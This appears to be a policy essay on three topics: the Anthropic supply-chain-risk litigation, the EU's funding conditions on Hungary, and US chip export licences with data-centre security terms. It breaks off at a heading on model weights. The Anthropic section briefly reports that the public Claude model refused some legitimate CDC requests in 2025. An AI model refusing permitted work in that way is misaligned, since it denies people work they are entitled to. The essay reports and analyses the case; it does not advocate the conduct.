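### Benefits and free speech

The Constitution limits how far a government can use money or contracts to control what private recipients say. The Supreme Court set the main limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), when it struck down a rule requiring HIV/AIDS grantees to adopt a policy against prostitution. The Court held, six to two, that the government may decide what its money pays for, and so could stop grantees from spending it to promote prostitution. But the government could not make a group profess the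 government's view as its own, because a group cannot hold a belief only while it is spending federal funds.

By that test, the "all lawful uses" term looks permissible, since it concerns only the product the department buys. A term forbidding Anthropic to criticise military uses of AI anywhere would probably fail, but the department never asked for one. Anthropic complained that officials had punished it for criticism it had already made, which lawyers call retaliation.

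*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) fits that complaint better. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its political views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise a group but may not use their power over other companies to punish its speech. Hegseth's announcement similarly told military contractors to cut ties with Anthropic.

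### The California rulings

Lin suspended all the measures on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her order left the department free to stop using Claude or switch to another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

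The government argued that the dispute concerned contract terms, not speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin, citing *Vullo*, found that a business dispute can involve protected speech. She noted that no one at the department had treated the two bans as a security risk in the two years they had been in force. Michael's four-page memo justifying the label listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk from the company had grown. Courts sometimes give the government more latitude over its own contractors' speech. Lin found that this latitude did not apply, because measures reaching every agency and Anthropic's private customers went well beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even if it had applied.

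The Northern District of California also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. Anthropic knew the department disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the label only after it sued. With earlier notice, it could have corrected an important mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a Claude model once the military is running it, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government later dropped the memo's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

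Lin thought Section 3252 did not fit either, because it targets covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. The regulations also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company.

Lin did reject one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, finding that the company had not argued it fully enough.

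### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was more willing to trust the department's judgement. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military gets AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability might itself justify the label. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

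On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also rejected the constitutional claims. On free speech, the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the label to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech".

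The two courts applied different statutes, so they could both be right about the label, and the looser wording of section 4713 made the label easier for the department to defend in the D.C. Circuit. The courts disagree more directly about motive. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he threatened to apply the label if Anthropic refused his terms, and he did not tell the company to stop talking to the press. But Michael's memo, written after the refusal, counted public statements against the company. Speech therefore probably played some part, though it is harder to say whether the department would have acted differently if Anthropic had kept quiet.

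The ultimatum also creates a difficulty for the government, because a saboteur would have had every reason to accept the terms and keep its access. The more clearly the label punished a refusal to sign, the less it looks like protection against sabotage.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

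The full court had not announced whether it would take the case by 20 November, and there is no sign of a decision since. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably take it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department is allowed to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but civilian agencies and private customers can still buy it.

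### Who should set the limits

The strongest argument for the department is democratic, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

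A supplier's restrictions can also cause practical problems. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call it when they needed an exception to one of its limits, which could be dangerous in the middle of an operation. Restrictions can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025, the public version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

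Anthropic agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and confined its argument to its own product. A developer knows how its model fails, and other equipment makers also decline to sell their products for uses they consider unsafe. A limit to "lawful" uses may be weak where the law has not caught up with the technology. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, keeping Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide.

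These positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. The government can insist on unrestricted use, the supplier can refuse, and they can stop doing business. The democratic argument supports replacing Claude, but it is not a reason for a civilian agency to stop using Claude to design a website. The argument would matter more if every leading developer imposed the same limits, because the military would have no other supplier to turn to. Contract terms are a poor substitute for legislation on surveillance and weapons, because they cover only one supplier's product and Anthropic could not check whether the department was complying.

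### How other developers responded

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. The court papers contain little about its terms. They describe a leaked memo in which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on. Amodei runs a rival company, but his memo suggests that OpenAI presented its deal as having some safeguards. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so any supplier that signed afterwards presumably accepted it in some form.

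The other suppliers' acceptance of Hegseth's terms is weak evidence that the punishment worked. Hegseth said on 24 February that they had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so they may have accepted without any threat. OpenAI also announced its deal too soon after the ban for the ban to have been the main reason. The demand had more effect than the punishment, because it led Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions before Hegseth threatened anything.

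If the punishment had an effect, it was probably on companies that have yet to negotiate. Lin reasoned that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which would work by frightening other developers and contractors. Industry groups told her their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. This effect is very hard to measure because a company that quietly drops a safety limit before talks begin would leave no public trace.

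*Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that a trade association also voiced concern after the September ruling. However, objecting in court costs a company much less than turning down a contract, and no other developer is known to have lost Pentagon business over the same limits.

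The government did not cut all ties with Anthropic either. In April 2026, while Lin's injunction was in force, the company discussed its new model, Mythos, with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. The government evidently wanted Anthropic's best model, which made a threat to cut the company off permanently less believable.

Hegseth's "any lawful use" requirement is still in place because Anthropic sued over the punishment, not the requirement. Neither court questioned the department's right to insist on it when choosing suppliers. But the requirement was set by a memorandum, so a later secretary could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

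## EU funds and the rule of law in Hungary

The European Union cannot replace a member state the way the Pentagon could replace Anthropic with another supplier, and it needs every member's consent for some of its most important decisions. In 2022 the EU froze most of Hungary's funding over corruption and the independence of its courts. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government passed some reforms, and the EU unblocked about €10.2 billion in December 2023, while also trying to get Hungary to stop vetoing support for Ukraine. Most of the rest stayed frozen until after voters removed Orbán in April 2026.

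### How EU structural funds work

The EU spends about a third of its budget on narrowing the gap between its richer and poorer regions. Its structural funds, also called cohesion funds, pay for projects such as railways, sewage plants and job training. A government agrees a programme with the European Commission, the EU's executive, then pays the builders and trainers and claims the money back from the Commission. Because most of the money arrives as reimbursement, the Commission can enforce a condition by withholding payment, and seldom has to recover money already spent.

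Hungary's share of EU cohesion funds for 2021 to 2027 is about €22 billion. The EU's pandemic recovery fund offered it another €10.4 billion. Together, these equal about a sixth of Hungary's 2023 GDP, a much larger stake than the highway money that persuaded American states to raise their drinking age.

### Three ways to attach conditions

The Common Provisions Regulation (2021/1060), the rulebook for the structural funds, sets enabling conditions that a country must meet before the Commission reimburses its spending. These conditions are meant to be prerequisites for using the money effectively and efficiently. Most apply to one type of spending. For example, a country that wants money for broadband needs a national or regional broadband plan. Four apply to all programmes, and one of these requires respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes the right to an independent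 court. The Commission decides whether a country has met a condition, without a vote by other governments.

The Recovery and Resilience Facility, which the EU created in 2021, pays for results instead of reimbursing costs. Each government writes a plan with milestones, such as passing a law, and targets, such as renovating a certain number of homes. The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, approves the plan by qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission then assesses each payment request, and a committee of national officials can block a payment by the same majority.

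A recovery plan must protect EU money against fraud, but its reforms only have to respond to the recommendations that the Council gives each country every year. These recommendations cover much of economic policy, so the reforms need no close connection with the budget. When the Council of the EU (2026) amended Hungary's plan, for example, it cited recommendations on price caps and pensions.

The conditionality regulation (2020/2092) covers the whole EU budget. It applies when breaches of the rule of law in a member state harm the EU's finances, or seriously risk harming them, "in a sufficiently direct way". The Commission proposes a penalty, such as suspending funds, and the Council adopts or changes it by qualified majority. The penalty must be proportionate to the effect on the budget. The government must still pay the people and organisations it owes EU money, so that they do not suffer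 for its conduct.

| | Enabling conditions | Recovery milestones | Conditionality regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission | Council on the plan, Commission on payments | Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Vote by governments | None | Qualified majority to approve a plan or block a payment | Qualified majority |
| Required link | Prerequisite for spending the money well | Response to the Council's recommendations | Rule-of-law breach that directly harms or threatens the budget |
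| Withheld from Hungary | Almost all of the €22 billion | €10.4 billion, apart from an advance of about €0.9 billion | €6.3 billion of the same €22 billion |

### Why the Court of Justice upheld the regulation

Hungary and Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the conditionality regulation. They argued that the EU was using its power to write budget rules as a pretext for policing national constitutions. Article 7 of the EU treaties already allows the EU to suspend a country's voting rights for serious breaches of the EU's values. But all the other governments must first agree that there is a breach, and Hungary and Poland had promised to protect each other. In their view, the regulation let a majority do what the treaties allow only by unanimous agreement. They also said the term "rule of law" was too vague to enforce.

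The Court dismissed both cases (C-156/21 and C-157/21) on 16 February 2022. It reasoned that governments pay into a common budget because they trust one another to spend it properly. That trust is misplaced if a country's prosecutors ignore fraud or its courts cannot review officials' decisions, so protecting the budget from such failures is a financial matter.

The Court also distinguished the regulation from Article 7, which covers every EU value whether or not money is involved. The regulation applies only if the Commission shows a genuine link between the breach and the budget, and it aims to protect the money rather than punish the breach. The Court did not find the regulation too vague, because it lists the principles that make up the rule of law and, in the Court's view, member states knew them well from their own constitutions.

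The regulation survived largely because of this narrow link. A law that let the Council withhold money for any breach of EU law would have been much harder to distinguish from Article 7.

In *Perils of Development Funding?* (2019), Mihály Fazekas and Lawrence King compared public contracts in Hungary and the Czech Republic and found more warning signs of corruption in those funded by the EU.

### The freeze of December 2022

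In April 2022, two days after Orbán won re-election, the Commission announced that it would start the procedure against Hungary. In September it proposed suspending 65% of the EU's commitments to three programmes, which covered environment and energy, transport, and regional development. Hungary offered 17 remedial measures, including a new Integrity Authority to look for corruption in EU spending. The Commission concluded in November that Hungary had not done enough and kept its proposal at 65%.

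On 15 December the Council settled on freezing 55% of the three programmes' funding of about €11.5 billion, which came to €6.3 billion instead of €7.5 billion. According to the Law Society Gazette's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters*, the reasons were Hungary's weak anti-corruption framework, conflicts of interest and systemic irregularities in public procurement.

The Council also barred new EU commitments to public interest trusts. These are foundations to which Orbán's government had transferred many universities, often with ministers or political allies on their boards. Students and researchers at these universities lost access to new funding from Erasmus+, the EU's exchange programme, and from Horizon Europe. The rule protecting people already owed EU money did not help them, because it did not cover future grants.

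In the same month the Commission approved Hungary's ten structural fund programmes but withheld reimbursement under the Charter condition. It objected to limits on judicial independence and academic freedom, the treatment of asylum seekers, and the "child protection law", which restricts what children may see about homosexuality and changing gender. The objection about judicial independence blocked almost all of the €22 billion, according to Telex's *European Parliament to sue Commission over partial release of Hungary's frozen funds* (2024). The €6.3 billion was therefore frozen twice, and Hungary had to satisfy both the Commission and the Council to get it.

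Hungary's recovery plan included 27 "super milestones" on corruption, the courts and auditing. Hungary had to meet all of them before it could receive any regular payment under the plan.

### Reforms on paper and in practice

Hungary set up the Integrity Authority in autumn 2022 and passed a judicial reform in May 2023. The reform gave more power to the National Judicial Council, a body elected by judges, and was meant to stop officials from discouraging judges who wanted to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The frozen money almost certainly caused these changes. Orbán's government had spent over a decade weakening the independence of the courts, and the new law closely matched the milestones in the recovery plan.

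There is much less sign of change in practice. The Integrity Authority could examine tenders and report problems, but it could not prosecute anyone. In December 2024 the Commission rejected an amended law on the university trusts because it still did not prevent conflicts of interest. Transparency International's corruption index, which combines the opinions of experts and business people, gave Hungary 42 points out of 100 in 2022 and 41 in 2024, the lowest score in the EU in both years. The index shows no improvement, though it might miss a recent one because opinions can lag behind events.

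The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found a similar weakness in the recovery fund as a whole. It concluded in 2023 that the fund's monitoring system measured whether countries were carrying out their plans but did not adequately measure what the plans achieved. A milestone that requires a law is easy to check, and a government can meet it without changing much else. In a 2024 report on the rule of law, the auditors found that the EU protected its budget better than before, though risks remained.

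Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's rule, that a government complies if the reward is worth more to it than what it gives up, helps explain why Hungary made some reforms and not others. The government was willing to give a judges' council more power in return for €10 billion. Independent investigations of public contracts, or university boards without political allies, would have made it harder for the governing party to reward its supporters. The child protection law was popular with the party's voters, and much less money depended on changing it.

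### The release of €10.2 billion and the lawsuit

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had fixed the problems with judicial independence. This made about €10.2 billion available for reimbursement. The Commission never published the decision, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AG*.

The European Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024 (case C-225/24). In February 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to annul the decision. Her opinion is independent and does not bind the judges, though the Court typically follows such opinions (Euronews, 2026).

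The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) sets out the main objections. The Commission had allowed payment before some of the laws it required of Hungary were in force or in use, without explaining why. It had not properly assessed the independence of Hungary's supreme court, the appointment of constitutional court judges, or whether judges were really free to refer questions to the Court of Justice. It also had not dealt adequately with newer laws that might cancel out the reforms.

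Ćapeta proposed that the Commission should not be allowed to pay until every reform it asked for is in force and effectively applied. She thought the Commission had to explain its reasons to EU citizens as well as to Hungary, because it was spending public money.

If the judges adopt this test, governments will find it much harder to get money with reforms that exist only on paper. But the Commission will also have less freedom to reward partial progress. A government that expects no money until it has completed every reform may not start, especially if some of the reforms threaten its hold on power.

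The Court has apparently not ruled yet. eucrim's *Case C-225/24* lists no stage after the opinion, and there is no sign that Parliament has withdrawn the case. Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said in June 2026 that he would ask Parliament to withdraw it or at least request a pause (Komuves and Szakacs, 2026, *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release*). He worried that Hungarians could lose funds because of the previous government's decisions. If the Court annulled the Commission's 2023 decision, the Commission would have to replace it, and might find that Hungary now meets the conditions.

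### How Hungary used its vetoes

Hungary could not veto any of the decisions to withhold its money. But the EU needs unanimity on foreign policy, tax and the size of its long-term budget, and Orbán could offer to stop blocking decisions in those areas in return for the money.

In November 2020, Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's seven-year budget and recovery fund in protest at the draft conditionality regulation. EU leaders ended the dispute by agreeing that the Commission would not propose measures under the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The regulation applied from January 2021, but the Commission did not use it against Hungary until April 2022, after the Hungarian election. Parliament had meanwhile sued the Commission for failing to act. It later dropped the case, which its own lawyers considered fragile, according to *EP Drops Rule-Of-Law Lawsuit against Hungary*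 (Őry, 2022).

In December 2022 Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. It dropped both vetoes in a deal in which the Council approved its recovery plan and cut the proposed suspension of funds from 65% to 55%, a difference of about €1.15 billion. If the plan had not been approved by the end of the year, Hungary would have permanently lost 70% of its recovery grants. The Council justified the lower percentage by citing the reforms Hungary had already made. But the Commission had assessed the same reforms and still recommended 65%, so the vetoes probably contributed to the reduction.

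The Commission released the €10.2 billion a day before an EU summit on Ukraine. There, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. That night he vetoed €50 billion in aid for the country, and he dropped the veto only in February 2024. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to be sued by European Parliament over Orbán 'blackmail'*, members of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee believed the Commission had given in to blackmail. The Commission replied that the two decisions were unrelated.

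The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove a bargain. Hungary had passed its judicial reform seven months earlier, and if the Commission was paying for Orbán's consent, it got only half of what it wanted. Ćapeta advised the Court to reject the claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because Parliament had not substantiated it well enough. Still, the Commission did not explain why it had departed from its own requirements, which makes a political motive more plausible.

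In the compliance model, Hungary's vetoes lowered *p*, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty. Unlike a US state that broke a grant condition, Hungary could threaten to block EU foreign policy if it was penalised. It had most to gain by doing so when the EU urgently needed its agreement.

### The money Hungary lost

The vetoes did not free all of Hungary's EU funds. Under the conditionality regulation, the EU cannot carry suspended commitments forward indefinitely. The 2022 commitments expired at the end of 2024 and the 2023 commitments a year later, and each time Hungary permanently lost roughly €1 billion. By 2026, only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion was left.

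A recipient under an ordinary freeze can wait for a friendlier Commission and then collect the full amount. These deadlines made waiting expensive, yet Orbán's government let both pass. Evidently, it either valued what it would have had to give up at more than €2 billion or hoped until near the end for a political deal.

### After the 2026 election

Magyar's party, Tisza, won enough seats in April 2026 to change the constitution. On 29 May he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced an agreement to conditionally unblock €16.4 billion of EU funds. Racz (2026), in *€16.4bn of EU funds to Hungary now conditionally unblocked*, put the total still blocked before the deal at €17.6 billion, so the deal did not cover about €1.2 billion.

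| Sum | Main conditions in May 2026 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €10 billion from the recovery fund | Carry out the revised recovery plan by the end of August | Commission still assessing it in early October |
| €4.2 billion under the conditionality regulation | Anti-corruption reforms | Council ended the suspension on 13 October |
| €2.2 billion under the Charter condition | Phase out the university trusts and deal with conflicts of interest | No release reported |

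The recovery money was the most urgent because Hungary would lose whatever it had not earned by the August deadline (Brussels Signal, *Brussels unblocks €16.4 billion for Hungary after Magyar agrees reforms as expected*, 2026). The Council approved a revised plan on 10 July, seven weeks before the deadline (Romanchenko, *The Council of the EU has granted Hungary access to €10 billion*). On 31 August, *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (Zsiros, 2026) reported the government's announcement that it had completed every milestone.

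Hungary formally notified the Commission of its reforms in early September, and the Commission proposed releasing the €4.2 billion two weeks later. The Council ended the 2022 measures on 13 October, also restoring access to Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). Another instalment would otherwise have expired at the end of the year.

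Three members of the European Parliament visited Budapest shortly before the Council's decision. One of them, the German Green Daniel Freund, has long campaigned for stricter enforcement against Hungary. Freund (2026), in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, described real change and said that the new laws largely met the Commission's conditions. But he thought the Commission should have waited to see whether the laws worked. For example, Hungary has decided to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, but the office will probably not start work there before mid-2027.

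Ćapeta's test might have ruled out such a quick release. Her opinion concerned enabling conditions, not the conditionality regulation, but the same objection applies to paying for a reform before anyone can tell whether officials follow it. The Commission had better reasons to trust Magyar than Orbán, since his new government had campaigned on these reforms. It also had a political interest in rewarding a friendlier government. Hungary has since lifted its two-year veto on repaying EU countries for weapons they gave to Ukraine, according to Ukrinform's *Hungary lifts block on Ukraine arms reimbursements*.

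It is harder to judge whether the frozen funds helped bring about the change of government. Unblocking them was one of Tisza's main campaign promises, and the economy had stagnated for three years, as Komuves and Szakacs noted. The conditions may therefore have influenced voters more than they influenced Orbán. But Magyar rose to prominence in 2024 through a scandal over a presidential pardon, and a weak economy would have hurt any government after 16 years in office. Poland also recovered its frozen EU money only after its 2023 election. In both countries, the new government was willing to reform, and the conditions gave it a list of reforms and a strong reason to act fast.

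Two disputes remain. According to Freund, Hungary still does not comply with Court of Justice rulings on asylum and on the rights of gay, bisexual and transgender people. The new government has the votes to change both policies and an incentive to do so, which suggests that meeting these conditions would hurt Magyar politically as well.

### AI in the EU's funding conditions

The Common Provisions Regulation lists 20 enabling conditions, four general and 16 for particular types of spending. None mentions AI. The EU adopted the list in 2021, three years before the AI Act, its main AI law. The condition on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights could still apply to AI indirectly. For example, a government that used structural funds to buy software for allocating welfare payments would have to ensure that the funded programme respected the Charter's ban on discrimination.

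Each country writes its own recovery plan and can include AI in it. Spain's plan has a component on its national AI strategy, so some of its money depends on carrying out AI projects and reforms. The component is mainly meant to develop and spread the technology. A plan could also include a milestone requiring the government to test the AI systems it buys, if the government and the Commission agreed.

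This approach may soon cover far more money. For 2028 to 2034, the Commission has proposed merging the structural funds, farm subsidies and several smaller funds into one fund of about €865 billion. Governments would receive payments for meeting milestones in a national plan, as in the recovery fund. The two main general conditions, respect for the rule of law and for the Charter, do not mention AI either. The member states and Parliament are still negotiating the proposal, according to the Council of the EU, so they could add a condition on AI.

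### Using EU funds to enforce the AI Act

The AI Act depends partly on national governments. Each must appoint authorities to supervise AI systems in its territory, such as software that screens job applicants, and give those authorities enough staff and money. A government could appoint an authority but give it almost no staff, like the AI incident office in the earlier example. The EU might then want to withhold funds from that country.

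The conditionality regulation would seldom allow the EU to withhold funds from a member state for neglecting to enforce AI rules. The Council would have to show that the neglect breached the rule of law and that it harmed the EU budget or seriously threatened to. An understaffed AI authority might let employers use discriminatory software without costing the EU budget anything. The required link to the budget is stricter than the germaneness test in US law, which requires only that a condition relate to the purpose of the grant.

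The regulation could apply if the AI system handled EU money. For example, if a ministry used a model to choose which companies received EU grants, the model favoured the governing party's donors, and no court would review the results, the Council could suspend the affected funds. But this would be an ordinary corruption case, and the Council could do the same if officials had chosen the companies without AI.

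An enabling condition would be more promising. Parliament and the Council could require a country to have a working AI authority before the EU reimburses its spending on digital projects, since a country that buys AI systems with EU money needs somebody competent to supervise them. Suppose a country has €1 billion for such projects, and a proper authority would cost €70 million over seven years. By the compliance rule, the government gains financially from setting one up if it thinks the chance of losing the €1 billion without one is above 7%.

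Applying the condition to all of a country's structural funds would increase the pressure. If the country received €20 billion, even a 0.35% chance of losing it would justify the €70 million. But the EU would have to explain why funding for unrelated projects, such as sewage plants, should depend on AI supervision. Respect for the Charter can be a condition for every programme because independent courts protect all spending from abuse, and AI supervision has no comparable role.

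Milestones in a national plan need the weakest link to the budget. The Council could recommend that a country strengthen its AI authority, which would give the country a reason to include that reform in its plan. But the government has to write the milestone into its own plan, and would push for one that is easy to meet, such as appointing an authority. A milestone that required the authority to inspect 50 high-risk systems a year and publish the results would be a better test of whether it was working.

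None of these conditions would have much effect on the safety of the most advanced models. The AI Act gives the Commission, not national governments, the job of supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Withholding Hungary's railway funds would not make those companies test their models more carefully.

When a government neglects its duties under the AI Act, the EU's usual remedy is for the Commission to sue it in the Court of Justice, which can impose fines without any link to the EU budget. Fines don't always work. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million over its asylum rules, plus €1 million for every day it failed to comply. If the daily fine ran without a break, the total passed €1 billion in late August 2026, and Hungary was still not complying in October.

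An AI condition could also be hard to keep. The conditionality regulation has no expiry date, and Hungary could not repeal it alone. But enabling conditions and milestones are tied to a budget period, so the EU has to agree on them again every seven years. Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can adopt the rules for each fund, but every government must agree to the overall budget. A government that disliked an AI condition could hold up the budget over it, as Hungary and Poland did in 2020 over the conditionality regulation.

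## Chip export licences with security conditions

The United States can withhold advanced AI chips from almost any country, because American companies design most of the best ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to use this power to build a worldwide system in which buyers who guarded their chips well could get more of them. The Trump administration never enforced it and instead made separate deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In November 2026 it restricted the renting of American chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. These measures concern where chips go, who uses them and how their owners protect them, and no published licence term requires anyone to test an AI model before releasing it.

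### What BIS controls and how it counts chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control chips that never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan. US export law still covers them because it applies to foreign-made chips produced with American technology or software. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some. A buyer's main alternative is a Chinese chip, and American controls on chipmaking equipment have limited how many China can make.

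BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length stops a company from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed at a different precision. The most strictly controlled category of AI chip starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. It also includes some weaker chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area.

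To measure an order or a data centre, BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips. A thousand H100s come to 15.8 million.

Wilfully breaking a licence condition is a crime, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and prison sentences of up to 20 years, and the violator may also lose the licence. A company can turn down a licence, but once it accepts one, the conditions work much like a mandate.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

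The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. The rule, reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to send powerful AI chips anywhere in the world. How easy the licence was to get depended on the buyer's country.

Companies based in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence after signing a promise not to pass them on to outsiders. BIS would normally refuse licences for China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Every other country got a national cap for 2025 to 2027. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the cap as a "default" allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. The capped countries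 included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states.

The United States could raise a government's cap by up to 100% if that government gave it assurances. The White House described these assurances as agreements to align a country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones.

| Limit in the rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
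|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Default cap for a country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Highest cap for a country that gave assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One authorised company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company at the end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

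The White House made the same conversion for small orders, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Those orders did not count towards a country's cap. This spared universities and small firms a lot of paperwork, but thirty front companies posing as independent buyers could have bought as many chips as the default cap allowed a whole country. Sellers had to send BIS a signed statement from each buyer and give notice of any shipment equivalent to about 200 H100s, so a large scheme would have left records.

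The cap also would not have prevented a country from training a very large model. 50,000 H100s in one place would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days at the speed assumed earlier for public supercomputers. BIS therefore relied on separate terms about who could train such models and where.

### More chips in return for better security

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, meaning a data centre owner that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance. It would then no longer need a licence for each order. Its chips would not count against the national cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. By 2027 a single approved company could have had 320,000 H100s in a country where all unapproved buyers together were limited to 50,000.

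Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply once and then build in most of the world, within limits. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States, and could have put up to 250,000 outside the United States and the allied countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those other countries. Companies from elsewhere, except those from embargoed countries, had to apply separately for each country where they wanted to build, and that country's government needed an arrangement with Washington.

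In return, approved companies accepted security terms. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Computer systems had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services was supposed to get unescorted access. Companies also had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers of advanced chips and network equipment.

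Some terms protected model weights directly. Companies had to store the weights of the most advanced models on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection. If a thief could copy a model through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a few well-defined functions, such as answering users' questions. For a model whose weights fill a terabyte, a connection sending about 63 kilobytes a second would trigger this restriction.

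Approved companies had to report their chips twice a year and let BIS inspect their sites and records. Companies applying country by country also had to explain how they would verify that the chips had not moved. In the rule, BIS suggested timing a signal between the chip and a trusted server nearby. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the server.

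BIS could revoke the status of a company that broke the terms, and refuse it more chips. This is a stronger threat than the operator of a public supercomputer can make to a user who has finished training a model, because leading data centres need new chips every few years. The rule also generally limited ordinary chip licences to one year.

### Controls on model weights

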